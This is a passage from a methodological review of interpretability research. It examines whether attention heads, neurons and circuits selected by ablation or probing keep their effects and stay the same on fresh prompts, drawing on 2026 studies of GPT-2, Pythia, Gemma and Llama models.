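*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses causal scores to select five copying heads. Each prompt consists of four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth word. A head's score is how much ablating it alone lowers the log-probability of that word. The researcher generated 200 prompts, ranked all 144 heads on half of them and kept the top five. On the other 100 prompts, these heads had the mean effect of 0.412 nats mentioned earlier. The mean for 1,000 random sets of five heads was 0.029 nats, and none of those sets had as large an effect as the selected heads.

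The paper does not give the mean effect on the discovery prompts, so the exact retention is unknown. But the heads' effects on the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.974. If that is close to the reliability, the linear formula implies a discovery mean of about 0.42 nats and a retention of about 98%. This is a rough estimate, because a rank correlation weights heads in the middle of the list as much as those at the top. The bias would be smaller than the standard error of the held-out mean, which is about 0.03 nats.

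Retention is probably higher here than for the demographic scores because these five heads have much larger effects than the others, accounting for about half of the summed effect of all 144 heads. The fresh prompts used the same template and pool of words as the old ones, so the 98% figure can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of copying.

The damage to copying exceeded the damage to arithmetic by 0.139 nats, which was already weak evidence that the heads are specific to copying (p = 0.078). The researcher then ran the whole pipeline once more with 500 prompts per task, having committed to report the result whatever it was. The heads' effect on copying was again larger than that of every random set. But the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats, 40% of the first estimate (p = 0.274).

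The winner's curse probably doesn't explain this drop, because both estimates used copying prompts that played no part in selection, and the arithmetic prompts played no part in it either. The first estimate may have been noisy. The result also differs in DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, where the selected heads had a held-out effect of 0.586 nats and the difference between tasks was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

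The same researcher found a bug in existing ablation code that fresh prompts would not have exposed. The code set part of the attention block's output to zero after the block had already mixed the heads together, so it did not remove any single head. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. The faulty ranking could still look stable because the same error would affect scores on both the original and fresh prompts.

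### Neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on choosing the right capital city from two options. Yavuz screened every neuron in two layers on ten questions and selected 12: the six with the largest measured effects and the next six according to a gradient estimate. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the model's margin for the right answer by 27% on those ten questions and by 24% on ten new ones. So 89% of the effect remained, although with so few questions anything from about 80% to 100% is plausible. Zeroing random neurons had practically no effect on either set.

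These neurons had little to do with capital cities. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were almost the same whatever the question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 from values of about 2.5. Setting them to zero therefore removes a nearly constant signal that the model relies on across questions. Because an effect like this varies little between prompts, selection inflates the estimate only slightly, and most of the effect should remain on fresh prompts.

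Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when asked for a long list, such as all 88 constellations. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used eight prompts and eight random seeds to look for small, permanent edits that prevent this. They settled on changing two neurons in the smallest of four models, three in another and 1,062 in the largest. In the fourth model, they switched off three experts, which are blocks of neurons that the model uses for only some tokens.

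They then froze the edits and tested them with new seeds on four rephrased prompts and two new ones. Loops fell from 46 of 384 responses to 12, a reduction of 74%. An edit can remove at most 100% of the loops on the discovery prompts, so the edits kept at least 74% of their original effect. The comparison is fair because the unedited models answered the same fresh prompts. The original loop rates would have been a misleading baseline because the models were known to loop on several of the original prompts, and loops might be rarer on other prompts even without an edit.

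The control results were mixed. For each model, Lazaridis and colleagues made five random edits that matched the selected edit in size and layer. The random edits did not do clearly worse than the selected ones for the mixture-of-experts model, or for the smallest model when it reasoned before answering. In those two cases, the loops may have become rarer because the model was disturbed at all, rather than because of the particular components edited.

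### What the measured cases have in common

The table lists two values for each case. They are correlations for Robbani, decreases in the margin for Yavuz, and reductions in loops for Lazaridis and colleagues.

| Study | Selected components | Discovery data | Fresh data | Discovery value | Fresh value | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robbani, age and party | Best of 1,024 heads | 18 groups in 4 wordings | Held-out wording or groups | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | 80–85% |
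| Robbani, race and religion | Best of 1,024 heads | 30 groups in 4 wordings | Held-out wording or groups | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 47–71% |
| *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* | Top 5 of 144 heads | 100 prompts | 100 prompts | Not given | 0.412 nats | About 98% (estimate) |
| Yavuz | 12 neurons from two layers | 10 questions | 10 questions | 27% | 24% | 89% |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | 2 to 1,062 neurons, or 3 experts | 8 prompts | 6 prompts | At most 100% | 74% | At least 74% |

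Averaging the last column would not give a replication rate, because the units differ and every study listed comes from researchers who measured their components on fresh data and found something worth reporting. Researchers whose effects disappear have less reason to write them up, so typical retention may well be lower. Some null results are published, though. In hallucination detection, for example, randomly chosen neurons did about as well as selected ones in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) and better on average in *NeuroActiSep* (2026).

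To estimate a real replication rate, someone would have to sample published screens, generate new prompts from each study's own source, and remeasure exactly the components that study listed. This would take little compute for template-based tasks with public code, because only the selected components need to be measured.

### Separating selection bias from changed conditions

The two confirmation sets recommended earlier, one from the old templates and one from new ones, separate the winner's curse from a change of conditions. Together with the discovery prompts, they give three measurements of the same components:

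- A: the effect on the discovery prompts
- B: the effect on fresh prompts from the same source
- C: the effect on prompts with new templates or from another dataset.

The overall retention is then a product of two ratios:

C / A = (B / A) × (C / B)

B / A measures the loss from selection, and C / B measures how much the effect depends on the conditions.

Robbani's data come close to this design for religion and party. The best head for that pair, in layer 11, had a discovery score of 0.60, and the held-out scores average 0.51. Robbani later measured the same head in prompts that also contained a survey question, at the point where the model gives its answer, and the score was 0.23. B / A is therefore 85%, C / B is 45% and overall retention is 38%. The winner's curse accounts for only about a quarter of the total loss, which the 0.60 and the 0.23 alone would not show. This share is approximate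 because some of the held-out scores come from splits in which a different head ranked first.

Noise is unlikely to explain the drop to 0.23, because model distances computed from two halves of the questions correlated at 0.98 or more for the attribute pairs with enough shared questions to check. The same head's score fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party. It rose from 0.33 to 0.49 for race and religion, so new conditions can also strengthen a correlation.

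### New counts, new words and natural language

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests a set of attention heads under several kinds of change. Each prompt contains 200 letters, some B and some C, and an instruction to continue with one of two unrelated words, "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. The researchers measured how much the model's preference between the words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and searched for heads whose ablation removes this change. They did this separately for four orderings of the letters.

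In three of the orderings, the counts determine the prompt, so the evaluation prompts were identical to the selection prompts and cannot reveal any selection bias. Only the random ordering provides fresh prompts, and on those, ablating about seven heads removed 87% of the effect. The paper does not give the corresponding figure for the selection prompts.

The heads kept most of their influence when only the counts changed. Averaged over the four orderings, ablation removed 84% of the original effect and 77% of the effect for three new pairs of counts, so C / B is about 92%. Changing the answer words mattered more. Ablating the same heads removed 77% of the effect with "yes" and "no", but 38% with "cat" and "dog".

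The researchers also selected new heads for each pair of words. Even the heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" removed only 64% of the effect. Part of the drop from 84% to 38% therefore occurs because the effect is harder to remove with a small set of heads, and the rest because the original heads are the wrong ones for these words. A researcher who finds a low C / B can distinguish between these explanations by repeating the selection under the new conditions.

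A larger test combined the four orderings with 256 pairs of answer words. The fixed heads met the paper's standard for a strong effect in only 6% of the 1,024 combinations. That standard requires ablation to remove at least 85% of the effect and patching to reproduce at least 70% of it, so many of the other combinations may still show a weaker effect.

The biggest change was from letters to sentences. The new prompts contained 16 reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. These prompts had a right answer, which Pythia-410M gave 77% of the time. The table compares the effects of ablating eight heads chosen in different ways.

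| How the eight heads were chosen | Share of the effect removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On prompts with sentences | 73% | 15.2 |
| On prompts with letters, answered by "yes" or "no" | 43% | 8.2 |
| At random, with the same number per layer | 6% | 0.8 |

After subtracting what random heads achieve, heads selected on letters do a little over half as well as heads selected for the task itself. Both kinds of prompt end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads may only help the model produce those words. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not show whether the heads do this or help weigh evidence.

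### Other datasets and other facts

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) lets us compare B with C for neurons. The researchers looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations in one language differ clearly from those in six others. They selected about 3,000 using 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They then replaced the activations of each language's neurons with the average for the other languages and measured how much the model's loss rose on separate Wikipedia text and on FLORES+, a collection of translated sentences.

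For the English neurons, the loss on English rose by 1.47 on Wikipedia and by 1.87 on FLORES+. For a set of neurons associated with both Chinese and Japanese, the loss on Chinese rose by 1.24 on Wikipedia and 1.12 on FLORES+, and the loss on Japanese rose by 0.92 and 0.89. C / B is therefore 127%, 90% and 97%, so changing the dataset reduced the effect little or not at all. The paper does not report the damage on the selection text. It was probably close to the damage on the other Wikipedia text, because the researchers selected neurons by their activations, not by damage.

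Yavuz found much less transfer in an experiment on individual facts. The questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz used a single prompt to select 12 neurons, then replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that had the intermediate answer, such as Simba, as its answer. In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Random neurons never produced this change, although the selected neurons had the advantage of being tested on the prompt used to choose them. The effects carried over to rephrasings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions, so a result like this supports only a claim about one fact and not a general account of how the model answers two-step questions.

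Whether prompts count as fresh from the same source or as new conditions therefore depends on the paper's claim. Rephrasings test new conditions if the claim is about one fact, but they are near-copies of the discovery prompt if it is about two-step questions. In the second case, measuring B requires other two-step questions.

The third measurement needs many templates or datasets, not only many prompts. Suppose the mean effect of a set of heads varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. With three new templates, the standard error of C is at least 0.029 nats, however many prompts each template produces. With 12 templates, it can be as low as 0.014 nats. Researchers should also express the effect as a share of the model's normal performance on each set. If the model does the task less well with the new templates, ablation has less performance to remove, so C will be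 smaller even if the same heads are fully responsible for the task.

### Rankings by one score, tested with another

Researchers sometimes rank components by what a probe or correlation can read from them, then test them by ablation. The effect may then disappear because the two scores measure different things, rather than because of selection bias or new prompts. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* reports a null result of this kind for Geneformer, one of the models of gene activity it evaluates. The researchers ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known links between regulatory genes and their targets. They then removed the top heads and measured how well the model predicted the effects of switching genes off, a task on which the intact model has an AUROC of 0.704.

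Removing the top five or the top ten heads left the AUROC at 0.704. Removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.701, not a significant change (p = 0.10). The researchers conclude that the information is spread over the whole network. But setting the output of an entire MLP block to zero, or of three blocks in a row, also left the AUROC at exactly 0.704. The AUROC may therefore be unable to detect the contribution of any component, so the null result is only weak evidence against these heads in particular.

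## Whether the same components are selected again

A researcher who repeats a screen on new prompts can get a different list of components with the same joint effect. In the running example with 100 prompts, about 10 of the 24 selected heads have a real effect, and two independent screens share only four or five selected heads. Yet if the effects are additive, removing the heads on either list lowers the log-probability of the right answer by about 2.0 nats on fresh prompts, because each list contains about 10 real heads and all real heads have the same effect. Both lists have the same retention, so measuring only retention will not show that they differ.

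The lists in this example differ because the scores are noisy, and more prompts would make them agree. Lists can also differ because of redundancy, which means that several components carry the same information or can take over each other's work. More prompts may not help then, and the consequences depend on the selection method. Suppose two neurons always fire together:

- A separate probe on each neuron gives both the same score, so they make the list together or not at all.
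- A single probe trained on all neurons, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, tends to keep one of the two. A small change in the data decides which.
- Ablating one neuron at a time may do little damage, because the other still supplies the information. Both can then be missing from the list.
- A search that removes parts one after another drops the first neuron it tries, since the second can replace it, and then has to keep the second.

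### The Jaccard index and selection frequency

The Jaccard index measures how far two lists agree:

J = number of components in both lists / number of components in at least one list

If both lists have k components and share c of them, J = c / (2k − c). An index of 0.5 therefore means that the lists share two-thirds of their components, and 0.8 means that they share 89%. Two random lists of k out of m components share k²/m on average, which gives

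chance level ≈ k / (2m − k)

Two lists of 24 heads drawn at random from 1,024 have an expected Jaccard index of 0.012. For lists that contain 31% of all candidates, the expected index is 0.18, so long lists look more stable than short ones even when selection is random. With very short lists, a single different component changes the index a lot. Two lists of seven components that share six have an index of 0.75.

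A component's selection frequency is the share of repeated screens that select it. The average number of components that two independent lists share is the sum of all the components' squared frequencies. Very different patterns of selection can therefore produce the same Jaccard index, which is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear on either list. For lists of 24 heads, an index of 0.6 could mean that 18 heads are selected every time and the other six places go to different heads each time, in which case a paper could name those 18 with confidence. It could also mean that 32 heads are each selected 75% of the time, in which case a paper could name none of them with confidence.

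In the running example with 400 prompts, a real head is selected 89% of the time and a head with no effect 0.3% of the time, but the index for two fresh sets of prompts is 0.65. So the index can be well below 1 even when 21 of the 24 heads on a list are right.

### Circuits from resampled data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change with the data. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year than the first.

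Méloux and colleagues first computed the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on every prompt for two of the tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. For gradient estimates of the same effects, it often exceeded the mean. They conclude that the signal is too weak to identify stable circuits from a limited sample.

Averaging makes the scores more precise than this suggests. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean for such an exact score and about 10% for a gradient estimate, so there is little doubt that the edge has an effect, but its rank is much less certain. If the true scores of two edges differ by 5% and their noise is independent, exact scores put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and gradient estimates about 36%. With about 32,000 edges, many will lie that close to the cutoff.

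To see how this affects whole circuits, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of model and task and reran the search on each using EAP-IG, a form of gradient attribution that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean prompts. They also ran the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets.

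These three averages cover different cases because the paraphrases exclude subject-verb agreement. For the five model-task combinations included in all three, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The first two averages also include a score of 1.00 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit has only one edge under most settings. Most of the Llama circuits for indirect object identification have fewer than a dozen edges, so replacing one edge can lower a pair's score below 0.8.

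Many of the unstable circuits also did not reproduce the full model's behavior well. For indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement, the bootstrap circuits from the Llama models disagreed with the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts. Researchers would not publish a circuit this inaccurate as an explanation, so its instability matters less. The GPT-2 small circuits for indirect object identification disagreed with the full model on only 11% of prompts, and their index was 0.67, so two circuits typically shared about 80% of their edges.

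Méloux and colleagues varied several search settings at once in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit. About half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, but the paper's table lists only four that appeared in more than 80%. The differences between circuits reflect the researcher's choice of method as well as noise in the data.

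### What bootstrap resampling adds

A bootstrap dataset contains about 63% of the original prompts, many of them more than once. Repeating some prompts and omitting others has two opposite effects on the Jaccard index.

Bootstrap resampling adds about as much noise variance to a head's score as the original sample did, so the total is about twice as large. In the running example with 400 prompts, the original list contains 21 real heads, while a bootstrap list contains about 16, the same as a list from 200 fresh prompts. But all the resamples share the original noise, which makes their lists more alike. If an ineffective head happened to score high on the original prompts, it will score high on most bootstrap datasets too. The table shows the expected Jaccard index for the top 24 heads.

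| Case | Two fresh sets of prompts | Two bootstrap datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No real heads | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 24 real heads, 100 prompts | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 24 real heads, 400 prompts | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The bootstrap overstates stability when the signal is weak and understates it when the signal is fairly strong, so a bootstrap index does not estimate how well two independent studies would agree. Similarly, an ordinary bootstrap does not correct effect sizes after selection. Comparing the index with the chance level k / (2m − k) is also misleading, because pure noise produces an index about eight times as high.

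Bootstrapping alone could thus explain a gap like the one between 0.43 and 0.75, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from bootstrap datasets disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, and circuits from new datasets disagreed on 15%. Repeated prompts are unlikely to quadruple the error, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts, which the paper does not give. The results therefore don't establish that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to new wording.

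A researcher who can generate new prompts should measure stability on independent datasets of the same size as the study's. If the dataset is fixed, comparing the components selected in two non-overlapping halves gives a valid estimate of stability, but for screens that use half as many prompts.

### Better estimates and separate templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that part of the instability comes from EAP-IG itself. The method moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in K steps. It multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient along the way:

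EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × average of g_k

Here a_k is the activation at step k, and g_k is the gradient of the metric with respect to it. The formula gives every step the same weight, although the activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that took place in that step:

CEAP score = sum of g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

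The difference matters if an activation changes most where the output doesn't respond to it. In their counterexample, one branch of a function contributes 0.67 to the output and another contributes 1, but the EAP-IG formula ranks the first branch higher. They prove that the exact version of CEAP always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches.

Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four samples of 1,000 without replacement and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. CEAP's circuits had a Jaccard index as high as EAP-IG's or higher, but they did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better. The proof concerns the order of scores within a simple function, so the link between that property and greater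 stability is the researchers' interpretation. Still, the comparison shows that a researcher can reduce instability without collecting more prompts.

Prompt wording is a separate source of disagreement between selections. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 single prompts and compared the circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Averaging scores over templates from both groups produces a circuit that depends on their proportions, which change from one random sample to the next. Screening each group separately avoids this.

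In models trained to write Python code, the contrast was weaker. Wu and colleagues kept about 5.2% of edges per circuit, and the mean index between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45 across models and tasks. They describe this as low, but it is well above the chance level of 0.03 and means that the circuits share roughly a third to three-fifths of their edges. These models seem to use overlapping but partly different circuits for different templates.

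A circuit found on one template can even favour the wrong answer on another. For the prompt "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 small gave the right verb form a probability 12 percentage points higher than the wrong one. With the circuit found for that prompt, the lead was 7 points. With a circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and", the wrong form led by 22 points. When the circuit from the first prompt was used on the second, it still favoured the right form. This is a single pair of prompts, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

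### Different edges with the same accuracy

Two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. The researchers grouped words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, with one condition for each band and a control condition that mixed them. For each condition, they generated three separate datasets with 1,050 training prompts each. Finding one circuit per model and dataset gave 75 circuits.

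They used ACDC, the search method of Conmy and colleagues, which removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. The table compares circuits from different datasets in the same condition. The accuracy ratio is a circuit's accuracy on test prompts from another dataset divided by its accuracy on test prompts from its own dataset.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance level | Jaccard index | Accuracy ratio |
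| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 1.017 |

In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same condition, yet the circuits worked equally well on each other's prompts. The datasets were new, so repeated prompts cannot explain the low overlap.

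Equal scores are weak evidence of equal function if the circuits do very little. In the study by Méloux and colleagues, five different settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges for indirect object identification in the instruction-tuned Llama model. All five disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, although some shared almost no edges. Perhaps none of them had much effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues ruled this out for their circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Each circuit beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges, and removing its edges from the full model reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

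They also examined the edges that appeared in only one condition. If these edges were specialised for, say, rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. The researchers added each condition's own edges to a core of edges found in all five conditions. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by an average of 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from, while random edges gave almost no gain. The core alone kept only 14% of the circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Including all edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the lost accuracy in the four larger models.

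This supports redundancy, since many different edges can complete the same core, but it doesn't establish that two circuits behave identically. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts, and average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree this way on 79% of prompts if both were 88% accurate, and on 92% if both were 96% accurate. The observed agreement is about what unrelated errors would produce, so different circuits may well fail on different prompts.

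Stability also depends on whether the selected components are heads or edges. Copying tasks rely on induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with this attention pattern belonged to the core, but fewer than 30% of edges recurred across datasets. Claims about which heads do the copying are therefore better supported than claims about how they are connected.

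Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most of the repeated searches. Doing this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. In the running example, majority voting over three screens of 100 prompts keeps an average of about nine real heads and less than one false head. Ranking once on all 300 prompts and keeping the top ten does slightly better. Voting is more useful when selection works in steps, as in ACDC, because one early decision can change many later ones.

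### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao and colleagues claimed in 2025 that a tiny fraction of a language model's neurons predicts and influences hallucination, the production of false answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with a slightly different method on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used three sets of questions: TriviaQA, the biomedical BioASQ, and NQ-Open, whose questions were typed into a search engine. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions for which the model's answers were all correct or all wrong. They then trained a probe on all 348,160 neurons to tell the two groups apart, with a penalty that set almost all its weights to zero, and counted the neurons with non-zero weights as selected.

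In Gemma, this selected 4 to 10 neurons per dataset. The probes predicted hallucination on held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.97 for BioASQ and 0.63 for NQ-Open. Switching off the TriviaQA neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant change. But switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half the drop may not depend on which neurons were switched off. In MedGemma, suppressing the BioASQ neurons lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. The significance tests compare the suppressed model with the intact model, not with the random controls.

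The choice of neurons was less reproducible than the predictions. Of the 22 neurons selected across Gemma's three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. With 200 examples and normally distributed activations, the highest of 348,000 correlations would be only about 0.33 by chance. It would be useful to have the same figure for randomly chosen neurons, since many neurons may be this strongly correlated with at least one other.

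Five bootstrap datasets gave mean Jaccard indices of 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues also trained a second probe with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons. At most a quarter of the originally selected neurons were among its top neurons. One would expect both results if the first probe had selected one neuron from each group of near-duplicates.

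No neuron was selected on all three datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, far more than the 0.0002 expected by chance, and TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, yet the probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. Two probes can therefore use no neurons in common and still detect much the same thing. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports using a few neurons to detect hallucination, but not the claim that hallucination is located in those neurons.

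### Claims that need a stable set

Detection needs only a stable effect. A researcher can freeze a probe and report its accuracy on fresh prompts, even if another sample would have led to a probe on other neurons. The same applies to steering a model by changing the output of a frozen set of components, but the researcher must test it on the kinds of prompts that users will write because, as the verb example shows, an intervention found with one template may backfire on another.

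A paper that names particular heads as the mechanism behind a behaviour needs a stable set. Those heads must at least be selected frequently on independent prompts, and the paper must also rule out that other heads perform the same function. The same applies to editing a neuron because it supposedly stores a fact, since the edit may fail whenever the model relies on a second neuron that holds the same information. An edit meant only to change behaviour can be judged by its effects, as with the repetition loops in the Gemma 4 models.

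Stability also matters for claims that two tasks use different mechanisms, because the overlap between their circuits should be compared with the overlap between repeated screens of the same task. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for words of different frequency had a mean overlap index of 0.366, close to the 0.385 for circuits from the same condition, so the low overlap between frequencies is not strong evidence of specialisation.

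If two screens produce different lists, a researcher can check for redundancy by removing the heads on both lists together on fresh prompts. In the running example with 100 prompts, each list has an effect of 2.0 nats, and the real heads they share account for about 0.85. If the effects are additive, removing both lists should have an effect of about 3.2 nats. A much larger effect would suggest that heads on one list compensate when heads on the other are removed. For correlated neurons, the researcher can group near-duplicates without using the labels and compute the selection frequency of each group. A group may appear in every screen even if no single neuron does, and the researcher can then make the claim about the group.
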